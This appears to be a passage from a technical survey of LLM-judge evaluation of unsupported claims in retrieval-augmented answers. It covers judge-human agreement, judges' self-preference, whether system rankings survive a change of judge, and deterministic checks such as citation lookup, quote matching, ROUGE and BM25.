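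The researchers agreed with the judge on 69% of the claims. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher didn't consider fully supported, so the judge's share of fully supported claims was about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers'. Some of the disagreement came from reports by one system, Elicit, whose claims the researchers often found confusing. Without Elicit's reports, agreement rose to 75%.

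*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) used a judge that was stricter than the human annotator. Perez gave language models a short brief of computed facts about a neighbourhood in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi, such as its population and shops, and asked them questions about the neighbourhood. The annotator and the judge, Claude Fable 5.1, then labelled 2,203 claims from the answers by whether each came from the brief and whether it was correct. They disagreed on 330 claims, and the judge chose the harsher label in 65% of these.

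The largest group of disagreements, 88 claims, concerned inference. For example, the human accepted the statement that convenience stores offer limited fresh produce as following from the brief, while the judge treated it as outside knowledge. Few people would dispute that the statement is true, so the two annotators differed over where it came from. The 88 claims alone would add 4 points to the unsupported-claim rate. When Perez reduced the labels to acceptable and wrong, agreement rose from 85.0% to 91.6%.

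The judge was sometimes more lenient than the human. In 51 cases, a model drew a conclusion from something it had already got wrong. The human counted the conclusion as another misreading of the brief, but the judge assessed it separately and accepted it as outside knowledge.

The two studies used different judges, subjects and instructions, so we can't conclude from them that Gemini is generally lenient or Claude generally strict. Hwang and colleagues told their readers to require support for every part of a claim, while the annotator in Perez accepted ordinary inferences. A reader's expertise may also matter. In another test, Hwang and colleagues asked experts which reports had better-supported claims. The experts agreed with the judge in 63% of comparisons on topics they knew, but in 53% when they had written the questions about their own research. The researchers suggest that specialists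 have more specific expectations about how much support a claim needs, though these figures come from only 60 and 75 comparisons.

When a person and a judge disagree, the person is not always right. Thakur and colleagues gave a sample of disagreements between GPT-4o and a human assessor to another person and another model, Llama 3.1, and both agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor. In other cases the judge clearly misses a lot. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored AI agents handling customer transactions. It caught about a fifth of the known types of problem, and in one batch it flagged nothing although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. That judge checked for more than unsupported claims, but its results show that a judge can report a rate of zero because it missed the problems.

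### Judging answers from the same model

Developers often use the same model to write answers and to judge them. If the judge favours its own model's output, a tendency called *self-preference*, the system could look better than it is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and all eight favoured their own. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

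A judge may score its own answers higher than other models' answers because they are better, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, so comparing these scores can't establish self-preference. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) avoid this problem by comparing different judges on the same answer, and they test whether a judge finds errors rather than which answer it prefers.

The researchers planted one false fact in the source passages for each question. For example, they changed a reported rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games in the US from 48% to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered from the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told which model had written it. The main analysis covers the 275 questions whose altered passages passed every quality check.

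The three writers and three judges form nine pairs. The table gives the share of answers containing the planted error that each judge flagged.

| Judge | GPT's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

GPT caught 78.1% of the errors in its own answers and an average of 82.4% in the others'. This may be because the errors in its answers were harder to spot, rather than because it goes easy on itself, since Grok caught only 77.8% of them. Gemini caught the most errors in its own answers, but it also caught more than the other judges did in everyone else's.

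For each answer *a* written by model *g*, Selvam and Ghosh therefore calculate

Δₐ = *Y*(*g*, *a*) − ½ Σ *Y*(*j*, *a*),

where *Y* is 1 if a judge flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum covers the two judges *j* that didn't write it. If GPT accepts its own answer, Grok flags it and Gemini accepts it, Δₐ is 0 − ½ = −0.5. How difficult the answer is can't explain a difference between judges who all read it. A judge's general strictness also largely cancels in the overall average, because each judge counts once as the writer's own judge and twice, at half weight, as an outsider.

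A judge was about as likely to catch the planted error in its own model's answer as the other judges were. The average difference was −0.5 points (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7), and the interval rules out an average loss of more than about 3 points. Because every judge read every answer, the table's cells give the same −0.5 without pairing. Pairing matters most for a developer who looks at one judge or one writer separately.

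Judges did flag answers that avoided the planted error less often when their own model had written them, by 4.3 points (interval 2.0 to 6.6 points). The other judges' extra flags may be correct, because the automatic label recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted error, while the judges had to flag any factual error. For example, one answer avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the agency with an accounting rule that the source attributes to another body. Grok correctly flagged the answer, but this was counted as a false flag under the automatic label.

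A human reviewer examined 25 of these apparent false flags. In 22, the judge had found another real error; in two, the automatic label was wrong; and one was unclear. Selvam and Ghosh conclude that the gap reflects a mismatch between the label and the judges' task, not self-preference.

The mismatch explains why correct flags looked false, but not why judges raised fewer of them on their own models' answers. If most of the flags were correct, a judge that raised fewer was missing more real errors, as a self-preferring judge would. The review can't show whether self-preference was the cause, because one person checked a small sample to find out what the flags were, not which judges had missed the errors. A small self-preference effect therefore remains possible for errors that nobody planted. The near-zero result also may not apply to claims that merely lack support, because all the planted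 errors were contradictions.

Rankings may show more self-preference because style can influence them more. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list, so writing style couldn't reveal which model had chosen them. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. A developer can avoid this effect by leaving the writer's identity out of the judge's prompt.

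## When does a comparison between systems survive a change of judge?

Developers who test two versions of a system often want to know only which one makes fewer unsupported claims. A judge can get both versions' rates of unsupported claims badly wrong and still rank the two correctly, because errors that shift both rates by the same amount cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other.

### When the errors cancel

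Suppose system 1 has a true unsupported-claim rate of *p*₁ and system 2 has a lower rate, *p*₂. If a judge has the same catch rate *c* and false-flag rate *f* on both, it reports *f* + *p*(*c* − *f*) for each, by the formula in the previous section. Subtracting removes the *f* at the front:

*q*₁ − *q*₂ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*c* − *f*).

The measured difference has the right direction whenever *c* is larger than *f*, as it is for any judge that does better than guessing. It is smaller than the true difference unless the judge is perfect. The table below uses the lenient and strict judges from the previous section, with true rates of 10% and 5%.

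| Judge | *c* | *f* | System 1 | System 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.60 | 0.02 | 7.8% | 4.9% | 2.9 points |
| Strict | 0.95 | 0.20 | 27.5% | 23.8% | 3.8 points |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

Both imperfect judges rank the systems correctly, but they distort the relative improvement much more than the difference in points. System 2 makes half as many unsupported claims as system 1, but a developer using the lenient judge would report a reduction of 37%, and one using the strict judge would report 14%.

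The strict judge's many false flags also make the difference it measures between systems harder to tell from chance. If the claims are independent, a difference of the expected size becomes statistically significant at about 1,040 claims per system with the strict judge, 540 with the lenient one and 210 with a perfect one.

The errors stop cancelling if the judge treats the two systems differently. Suppose the strict judge's false-flag rate rises to 0.26 on system 2 only, perhaps because that system paraphrases more. Its measured rate becomes

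0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.26 = 29.5%,

which is higher than system 1's 27.5%, so the better system now looks worse. A rise to 0.24 would already have made them level.

More generally, if the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate are higher on system 2 by Δ*c* and Δ*f*, then

*q*₁ − *q*₂ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*c* − *f*) − *p*₂Δ*c* − (1 − *p*₂)Δ*f*.

When 5% of system 2's claims are unsupported, a one-point rise in the judge's false-flag rate on that system raises its measured rate of unsupported claims by 0.95 points, but a one-point rise in the catch rate raises it by only 0.05 points. Even if the strict judge caught every unsupported claim from system 2, the measured difference between the systems would shrink by only a quarter of a point. For systems that rarely make unsupported claims, the direction of the difference therefore depends mostly on whether the judge raises false flags equally often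 on both.

A change of judge is less likely to reverse the order of two systems when their true rates are far apart. If system 1's true rate were 40% instead of 10%, the strict judge's false-flag rate on system 2 would have to rise from 0.20 to 0.48 before the order reversed.

### Three ways to repair an answer

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three ways of correcting answers, with three judges scoring the results. It starts with 916 RAGTruth answers that a trained detector had flagged as faulty. Human annotators had found faults in 740 of them and none in the other 176.

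A simple program split the answers into 7,926 claims, and Qwen-2.5-32B estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The 3,014 claims with a probability below 0.5 were selected for repair. One method deleted the claim, another replaced it with text from the source, and a third had a smaller model rewrite it. If a rewrite failed an automatic check, the program tried a replacement, and if a replacement failed, it deleted the claim.

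In one example, the source says that a woman could be sentenced to 15 years in prison. The answer's claim repeats this but adds the date of her arrest, which the source doesn't give. Deletion removes the whole claim, including the supported part about the prison term. The other two methods remove only the date.

The judges read each complete answer and marked any unsupported passages. Each rate is the share of answers counted as unsupported, meaning those with at least one marked passage.

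| Judge | Original | After deletion | After replacement | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

The methods rank in the same order with all three judges, with deletion giving the lowest rate and rewriting the highest. Only Llama's 1.4-point difference between replacement and rewriting could easily be due to chance. The size of the improvement from the repairs depends much more on the judge. Deletion lowers the rate by 39.2 points with Qwen, 26.1 with Llama and 4.3 with Gemma. Mulakkayala and colleagues say the effects differ by up to about a factor of nine, which is right for deletion, but the reductions for rewriting are 28.4 points with Qwen and 1.5 with Gemma, a factor of more than eighteen.

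The judges also disagree about individual answers. Kappa between pairs of judges ranges from 0.07 to 0.48, and their agreement with the human labels on the original answers ranges from 0.03 for Gemma to 0.32 for Qwen.

The difference formula explains part of this pattern. Among the 176 answers that the annotators considered clean, Qwen flagged 74%, Llama 78% and Gemma 98%. Combining these false-flag rates with the overall rates gives catch rates of 98%, 94% and nearly 100%. The factor *c* − *f* is therefore about 0.24 for Qwen, 0.16 for Llama and 0.02 for Gemma, so Gemma's scores could show only a tiny part of any improvement.

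But these factors are too small to explain the reductions. If error rates had stayed constant, the fall could have been at most 19 points with Qwen, 13 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma, even if deletion had removed every fault from all 740 faulty answers. The actual falls were two to three times as large.

Qwen flagged 54% of the answers after deletion, also well below the 74% it flagged among the clean originals. Since the share a judge flags can't normally be below its false-flag rate, that rate must have fallen after the repairs. The annotators may have missed some faults that the repairs then removed, in which case Qwen's original false-flag rate was lower than 74%. The repaired answers were also shorter, which is another likely reason.

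### Could shorter answers alone explain the agreement?

The answers kept 62% of their claims after deletion, 72% after replacement and 79% after rewriting, and the judges' rates follow the same order. When whole answers are counted, removing text tends to lower the rate even if that text was supported.

Many of the claims sent for repair were probably supported already. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 2,584 of them to the human annotations, and the annotators had marked no fault in 60% of these. The repairs also changed 84% of the answers that the annotators considered free of faults.

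A rough calculation shows how much length could matter. Suppose the program had chosen claims at random and removed enough to leave the same number as each repair did. Assume also that every answer had the average 8.7 claims and that a judge's flags fell independently on each claim. If a judge flags a share *q* of the original answers, it would then flag

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*m*/8.7)

of the answers that have *m* claims left. The average *m* is 5.4 after deletion, 6.2 after replacement and 6.9 after rewriting. Each cell below gives the observed rate, followed by the rate expected from random removal.

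| Judge | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 54%, 82% | 62%, 86% | 65%, 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65%, 78% | 69%, 83% | 71%, 86% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 95%, 95% | 96%, 97% | 98%, 98% |

Random removal would have put the three methods in the same order under every judge, so the judges' agreement on the order is weak evidence that deletion is the best way to remove unsupported content. Gemma's entire reduction could come from length, since its observed rates are within a point of the expected ones.

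Length can't fully explain the drops, because Qwen's and Llama's rates fell well below those expected from random removal. The repairs must have removed text that these judges flag. Qwen's rate may have fallen further partly because Qwen both chose which claims to repair and judged the result. Mulakkayala and colleagues added the other two judges for this reason.

After subtracting the expected effect of length, the order is no longer the same for Qwen and Llama. Qwen's rate is 27 points lower than expected after deletion and 23 after rewriting, while Llama's is 13 points lower after deletion and 15 after rewriting. These differences are small and the assumptions are crude. In particular, real flags tend to cluster in certain answers, which would make random removal less effective than the calculation suggests.

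Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that a developer can make a repair method look arbitrarily good on this metric by deleting more of each answer. They did not test whether the repaired answers were still complete or useful. Counting claims instead of answers would remove much of the problem, because random deletion leaves the share of unsupported claims unchanged on average.

Length can still affect a claim-level comparison if longer answers contain a different kind of material. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) had a model answer 50 questions under three instructions, using the same passages each time. They scored the answers with RAGAS, with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

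| Instruction | Average length in tokens | RAGAS score | Score adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| No guidance on length | 62 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Detailed answer | 249 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

With the same judge throughout, the short answers score higher than the detailed ones before the adjustment for length and lower after it. Levy and colleagues conclude that the short answers' advantage comes from having fewer claims to check, but RAGAS scores the share of supported claims, so having more claims doesn't lower the score by itself. The detailed answers scored lower before the adjustment because a larger share of their claims were judged unsupported. The instructions were also meant to change length, so adjusting for it removes part of what the experiment compared.

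### Replications with a second judge

Other studies compared systems or settings, then repeated the scoring with another judge. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, whose two trained checkers agreed on about three-quarters of the claims, tested how to make a small model's citations more reliable. The model ran on a laptop and wrote cited research summaries for 63 questions, each based on a published paper. In one setting, it received the papers cited by that paper, and in the other it received whatever the search step found. The study also varied how many characters of each source the model could read. The table gives the share of cited claims that each checker marked as supported.

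| Characters per source | Cited papers: DeBERTa | Cited papers: HHEM | Search results: DeBERTa | Search results: HHEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36.7% | 41.9% | 44.6% | 43.8% |
| 800 | 51.3% | 50.4% | 55.4% | 55.1% |
| 1,200 | 52.4% | 58.5% | 57.2% | 58.1% |
| 1,500 | 58.0% | 64.5% | 58.1% | 60.7% |

Showing 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 raised support scores with both checkers. For claims based on the cited papers, support rose by 21 points with DeBERTa and 23 with HHEM. For the search results, the gains were 14 and 17 points.

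The comparison between search results and cited papers was less stable. At 1,200 characters, DeBERTa scored the search results 4.8 points higher, while HHEM scored the cited papers 0.4 points higher. At 1,500 characters, DeBERTa's scores for the two were practically equal, while HHEM's differed by 3.8 points. The paper used DeBERTa's result to conclude that support depends on how much of a source the model is given, not on whether it is the right source. DeBERTa's 95% interval for the difference extends about 5 points either way, so HHEM's result doesn't clearly contradict it, but only DeBERTa's scores nearly matched at 1,500 characters.

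In the table, replacing DeBERTa with HHEM as the checker changed the scores by between −0.9 and +6.5 points, depending on the setting. The gap between two settings could therefore change by at most about 7 points, the difference between those extremes, so a larger gap could not have reversed. Despite this variation, the overall support rates with the two checkers were almost the same, at 51% and 52%.

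In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) found much more even shifts. They trained a medical assistant to search for evidence and cite it, and compared eight systems on 800 medical questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored every system on the main measure, the share of claims that have no citation or aren't supported by the cited evidence.

| System | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
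| MedAgent-R1, full training | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o with the same search tools | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| Self-RAG | 12.5% | 13.1% |
| MedRAG | 14.9% | 15.5% |
| MedAgent-R1, before reinforcement learning | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with standard retrieval | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| Search-R1 | 25.2% | 26.0% |
| MedAgent-R1, rewarded for correct answers | 31.8% | 32.5% |

The order is identical under both judges. (The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.97, but the order in its table would give exactly 1.) The main finding also holds. Training that rewarded only correct final answers nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims, from about 17% to 32%, while training that also required supported claims reduced it to about 5%.

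This was an easy test for the ranking, because Gemini's rates are all 0.5 to 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5's and the smallest gap between neighbouring systems is more than a point. The two judges also agreed unusually well on individual claims, with a kappa of 0.81 on a sample of 200. The result supports these rankings, but it doesn't show whether they would hold with a judge that differed more from GPT-5.5.

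Levy and colleagues similarly write that changing the judge shifts their RAG systems' scores but preserves the ranking of the main systems, and they treat a third judge as further support. Their tests give only limited evidence. In one, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80 answers from two systems. The judges' average scores were 0.88 and 0.86, and their scores were within 0.1 of each other on about two-thirds of the answers.

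Levy and colleagues tested a third judge, Claude Opus 4.7, on 220 answers taken from all their runs. Its average score was 0.70, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.1 on the same answers. When they split the scores into passes and failures at 0.5, kappa was 0.35. They don't report how Opus 4.7 ranked the systems, so the test measures agreement on individual answers but can't show whether the same systems still scored higher.

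Levy and colleagues also asked two language models to compare 12 closely related configurations in pairs. They mostly chose pairs with similar RAGAS scores, and the models called 79% of the comparisons ties. The resulting order ran slightly against the RAGAS order, with a rank correlation of −0.36, but with only 12 configurations this is compatible with no relationship. They therefore limit their main conclusions to larger differences between types of system.

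A ranking can survive even when judges disagree about many answers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares methods that use a model's uncertainty to predict which of its answers are wrong. Replacing the Llama judge with Qwen2.5-72B left the ranking almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.995 across nine comparisons. But for answers from Mistral 7B, the two judges gave the same yes-or-no label only 72% of the time. All the methods made predictions about the same answers, so a doubtful label could affect them in similar ways.

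### When the result depends on the judge

In one pilot study, Mohammadi found a comparison that changed with the judge and another that held. Each question had three parts, and the reference material covered only some of those parts. For example, the material might cover whether a student's overseas degree qualifies and which English score is required, but not whether the student's grade average is high enough. A good answer uses the material for the covered parts and makes no claim about the rest.

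Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered 30 such cases five times under two prompts. One prompt only supplied the material, while the other added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged every part of every answer, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 later judged the same answers.

| Measure and prompt | Haiku as judge: Claude, Llama | Sonnet as judge: Claude, Llama |
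|---|---|---|
| Parts handled correctly, no instruction | 54%, 44% | 30%, 32% |
| Covered parts with an added unsupported claim, no instruction | 25%, 26% | 56%, 41% |
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim, no instruction | 71%, 90% | 85%, 93% |
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim, with instruction | 0%, 6% | 2%, 9% |

With Haiku as the judge, the share of parts Claude handled correctly was 10 points higher than Llama's (95% interval 1 to 19). With Sonnet, it was 2 points lower, and the interval of −11 to +8 includes zero. The Haiku result was already fragile because its interval only just excluded zero.

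The gap disappeared because the new judge changed the two models' scores by different amounts. For covered parts, the share of Claude's answers found to contain added claims was 31 percentage points higher under Sonnet than under Haiku, while Llama's was only 15 points higher. These shares had been almost equal under Haiku, so changing the judge removed one difference between the models and created another. Haiku may have been lenient towards its own answers, but the models also write differently, and Mohammadi notes that the data can't separate these explanations.

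The effect of the instruction was much larger and hardly depended on the judge. The instruction reduced unsupported claims about uncovered parts by 71 points for Claude and 84 for Llama when Haiku judged the answers, and by 83 and 84 when Sonnet did. Both judges come from Anthropic, so these results don't show how a judge from another company would score the answers.

Mohammadi labelled three samples of 30 parts by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. Under an early version of the rules, Haiku agreed with 28 of the 30 labels (kappa 0.89). In both disagreements, a correct answer contained an extra claim, so Mohammadi added a separate verdict for such answers. In the next sample, agreement fell to 18 of 30 (kappa 0.45). Mohammadi reviewed the 12 disagreements and found five labelling errors, three claims the judge had missed and four borderline cases.

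Clearer rules for borderline cases improved agreement only modestly. In the last sample, Haiku agreed with 20 labels (kappa 0.52) and Sonnet with 22 (kappa 0.61). Two extra matches are too few to show that Sonnet is the better judge. These answers also came from the prompt with the instruction, so the labels can't show which judge was right about the 10-point gap, which appeared without that instruction. The drop from 28 to 18 shows that good agreement under one set of rules is weak evidence of good agreement after the rules change.

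Mohammadi also compared the pilot's judge with RAGAS on 20 of the hand-labelled answers, asking only whether each contained at least one unsupported claim. The judge matched the human label on 19. RAGAS gave every answer a score below 1, including the five that Mohammadi considered clean, because it counted advice, sums based on the supplied figures and statements that information was missing. If any score below 1 counts as a failure, RAGAS flags all 15 faulty answers and all five clean ones. Its catch rate and false-flag rate are then both 100%, so *c* − *f* is zero and any two systems would look equally bad. No other cut-off separated the clean answers from the faulty ones.

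A trend within one system can also depend on the judge. Akarsu and colleagues found a decline in GraphRAG's faithfulness, but it disappeared from GPT-4.1's scores once that judge accepted nearly every answer, which left little room for a decline to show.

When Akarsu and colleagues tested GraphRAG on 200 questions based on Wikipedia, the judges GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 gave opposite trends. As the questions required longer chains of facts, the share of answers that GPT-5.4 judged faithful rose from 42% to 58%, while GPT-4.1's share fell from 94% to 80%. GPT-5.4's rise could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), but GPT-4.1's fall is less likely to be (*p* = 0.02). Across all 600 answers from three systems, the judges agreed barely more often than they would by chance (kappa = 0.02). Someone who used only GPT-4.1 could conclude that longer chains make GraphRAG's answers less faithful, which GPT-5.4's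 scores don't support.

Rankings of several systems can fail in the same way. Before collecting the main results for *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) predicted that rankings would remain stable across judges. They had five judges choose the better answer in 4,000 pairs of answers from nine chatbots. A user had already voted on each pair. They then compared each judge's ranking of the chatbots with the ranking from the users' votes, using *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

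Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking of the chatbots and the voters' ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67, below the predicted 0.8. GPT-6 Luna, which had the lowest tau, reversed the voters' order for 15 of the 36 pairs of chatbots. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reversed only two. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each reversed six, so using a stronger model did not bring the ranking closer to the voters'.

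The judges' errors differed between systems partly because the judges favored some companies' chatbots over others. GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's chatbots 24.5 points higher than the voters did, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored them 11 points lower. Collecting more verdicts can't remove a difference like this. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair of chatbots, GPT-6 Luna didn't reliably prefer the same chatbot as the voters in 16 of the 23 pairs that Han and Kim tested this way.

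These judgments are about which answer people prefer, and that leaves more room for taste than whether a source supports a claim. Han and Kim also ran GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its poor agreement. Still, the result shows that rankings can be unstable even when each is based on hundreds of verdicts.

### What makes a comparison more likely to hold

How large a difference must be to survive a change of judge depends on how unevenly the change shifts the systems' scores. In the *MedAgent-R1* comparison, changing the judge moved all the rates by nearly the same amount, so even a gap of about one point stayed in the same direction. In Mohammadi's pilot, switching from Haiku to Sonnet lowered Claude's share of correctly handled parts by 24 points and Llama's by 12, which erased a 10-point gap. A 20-point gap would have survived that switch, but another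 judge might have shifted the scores even more unevenly.

The judge's errors are more likely to cancel when the two systems produce similar outputs. If one system writes short factual sentences and the other gives long explanations with advice, the judge may raise false flags at different rates on the two. Developers can reduce this problem by asking both systems for answers of about the same length and using the same rules for refusals and advice. They can also report the number of claims per answer next to the unsupported-claim rate, so readers can see whether an improvement came with a loss of content.

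Testing both systems on the same questions and documents also helps, because a confusing source passage that causes false flags for one system is likely to cause them for the other, and the effect largely cancels. Akarsu and colleagues' trend lacked this protection because it compared different questions, some with short chains and others with long ones.

Pairing also makes small differences easier to detect. When Llama was the judge, the share of answers rated unsupported was 3.8 percentage points higher with replacement than with deletion. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared two versions of each answer and found this difference statistically significant. The same rates from two unrelated sets of 916 answers would give a *p*-value of about 0.08.

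A judge that flags nearly all answers, or nearly none, can also hide a real difference between systems. Suppose half of the answers are unsupported and a judge flags 95% of all answers. Even if every answer it accepts is supported, its false-flag rate is at least 90%, so *c* − *f* can't exceed 0.10. A true difference of 20 points would then appear as 2 points or less. The same limit applies to a judge that flags only 5% of these answers, because its catch rate is at most 10%. A low flag rate alone doesn't show a problem with the judge, since the system may make few unsupported claims. Planting some obvious errors in the answers would show whether the judge misses them.

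Agreement among several judges doesn't rule out an unlucky sample, because they all score the same answers. In the comparison of dental coaches described earlier, all five judges flagged the Qwen-based coach more often than the Granite-based one, though for one judge the difference was only two answers out of 200. The Qwen-based coach may have happened to write a few unusually bad answers in that sample, and only a new set of answers would show whether the difference was real.

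## How do checks without an LLM judge work?

A judge's score can change with the model, its version and the date of the run, so some developers prefer deterministic checks. These differ in how much they infer from the text, and range from looking up a document number to running a small model trained to recognise when evidence supports a claim.

The prison-term example from the repair study by Mulakkayala and colleagues shows the differences. The source sentence is "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." The claim adds an arrest date: "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison."

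### Cited identifiers

Checking whether a cited document exists doesn't require interpreting any text, so a program can do it. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, extracts each cited law and looks it up in a database. The result stays the same unless the report or the database changes. The lookup catches only invented laws, so the benchmark uses an LLM judge for questions of meaning.

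If someone has listed the documents an answer should cite, a program can also score the choice of citations. Let *C* be the set of cited documents and *G* the reference list:

precision = |*C* ∩ *G*| / |*C*|

recall = |*C* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer that cites documents 4, 7 and 9 when the list contains 4 and 8 has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.4.

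Akarsu and colleagues scored their aerospace answers with a program that searches each answer for exact requirement identifiers. It tries the longest identifiers first and ignores lookalikes such as "SHA-256". An invented identifier lowers precision if it starts like a real one.

The formula doesn't specify which documents belong in *C*. On average, GraphRAG gave the model 11 to 15 items to read, depending on the setting, and only 12% to 23% of them were on the reference list. The model then cited three to five, with a precision of 48% to 65%. GraphRAG was the worst system in every setting when scored on what it retrieved, but the best or tied for best when scored on what its answers cited. Akarsu and colleagues think this difference explains some of the contradictory results in earlier comparisons.

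The reference list can also be too short. Long documents often repeat a fact, and if the list includes only one location, it penalises a system for citing another. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) rescored published systems so that any quote supporting the fact earned credit. Among the 34 systems with an original F1 above 0.6, rescoring reversed the order of 18.4% of pairs.

Some scores that look deterministic still depend on a language model. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), a language model extracts the citations from an answer before a program counts the matches, so the score can change if the model extracts different ones. The matching rule is also loose. It accepts a citation if either string contains the other, so "Smith" would match "Smith v. Jones".

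None of these scores depends on what the claim says. If the prison claim cites the right article, it gets full marks despite the arrest date.

### Verbatim quotations

Some systems attach a quotation to each claim, as the models did in the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues. A program can check that the quotation appears in the document by removing differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, then searching for the exact string.

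A match proves only that the quoted words are in the document, not that they support the claim. If a system attached "15 years in prison" to the example claim, the quotation would pass even though it doesn't mention an arrest. A fragment can even reverse the meaning. If the document contained the sentence "She could not be sentenced to 15 years in prison", the words "be sentenced to 15 years in prison" would still match.

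Running the same search on the claim is less useful, because it rejects fair paraphrases as well as invented claims. A claim copied word for word usually passes the "according to" test, but it may be irrelevant. In one of the repairs, for example, the program replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with the source's complaint about the menu.

### Numbers, dates and names

Invented details often include a number, date or name. A program can look up each number, date and name from the claim in the source, and flag the claim if any is missing.

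Here *E*(*c*) is {March 26, 15} and *E*(*s*) is {15}, so the program flags the claim and shows that March 26 is missing. Mulakkayala and colleagues included this test in their check on repaired text to stop repairs from adding new numbers, dates or names.

The program has to treat "March 26" and "26 March" as the same date, and "fifteen" and "15" as the same number. Even then, it will flag correctly calculated numbers, such as George Harrison's age in the earlier example. Names are harder to find than dates, and programs often use a small trained model to find them, which adds its own errors.

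A pass means only that the items occur somewhere in the source, so "She has already spent 15 years in prison" and "She could not be sentenced to 15 years in prison" both pass.

### Shared words

Overlap measures count how many words the claim and the source have in common. Programs first split the text into *tokens*, which here are simply lower-case words. Let *T*(*c*) and *T*(*s*) be the sets of tokens in the claim and the source. Two common measures are

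share of claim tokens found = |*T*(*c*) ∩ *T*(*s*)| / |*T*(*c*)|

Jaccard similarity = |*T*(*c*) ∩ *T*(*s*)| / |*T*(*c*) ∪ *T*(*s*)|.

The claim has 13 tokens and the source sentence has 9. They share six: "she", "could", "15", "years", "in" and "prison". The proportion of the claim's tokens that appear in the source sentence is 6/13, or 0.46. The claim and the source sentence together contain 16 different tokens, so their Jaccard similarity is 6/16, or 0.375.

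*ROUGE*, a family of measures developed for summaries, counts matching sequences of words. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words. If the claim has *a* sequences, the source has *b*, and *m* sequences match, then recall is *m*/*b*, precision is *m*/*a* and F1 is 2*m*/(*a* + *b*). ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

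The table compares the example claim with a rewritten version from the repair study and with a copy of the source sentence that has "not" added.

| Claim | Supported? | Share found | Jaccard | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. | In part | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| She could face 15 years in prison. | Yes | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
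| She could not be sentenced to 15 years in prison. | No, contradicted | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The last claim contradicts the source, but nine of its ten tokens occur there. It scores higher than the supported claim on every measure, so no cut-off would accept the supported claim and reject the contradicted one. ROUGE-L doesn't help, because the shared words are in the same order, which makes its F1 scores equal to those of ROUGE-1.

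Overlap scores also depend on the length of the evidence. If all seven tokens of a claim occur in a passage with 150 different tokens, the share found is 1.0 but Jaccard similarity is 0.05. Long passages contain most of the common words, so an unsupported claim can have a high share by chance. Low overlap is a reason to look at a claim, but neither a high nor a low score shows whether the source supports it.

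### Ranking passages with BM25

In most overlap measures, "in" counts as much as "sentenced". *BM25*, a formula that search engines use to rank passages, gives more weight to rare words:

score(*c*, *d*) = Σₜ IDF(*t*) × *f*ₜ(*k* + 1) / [*f*ₜ + *k*(1 − *b* + *b*|*d*|/*L*)]

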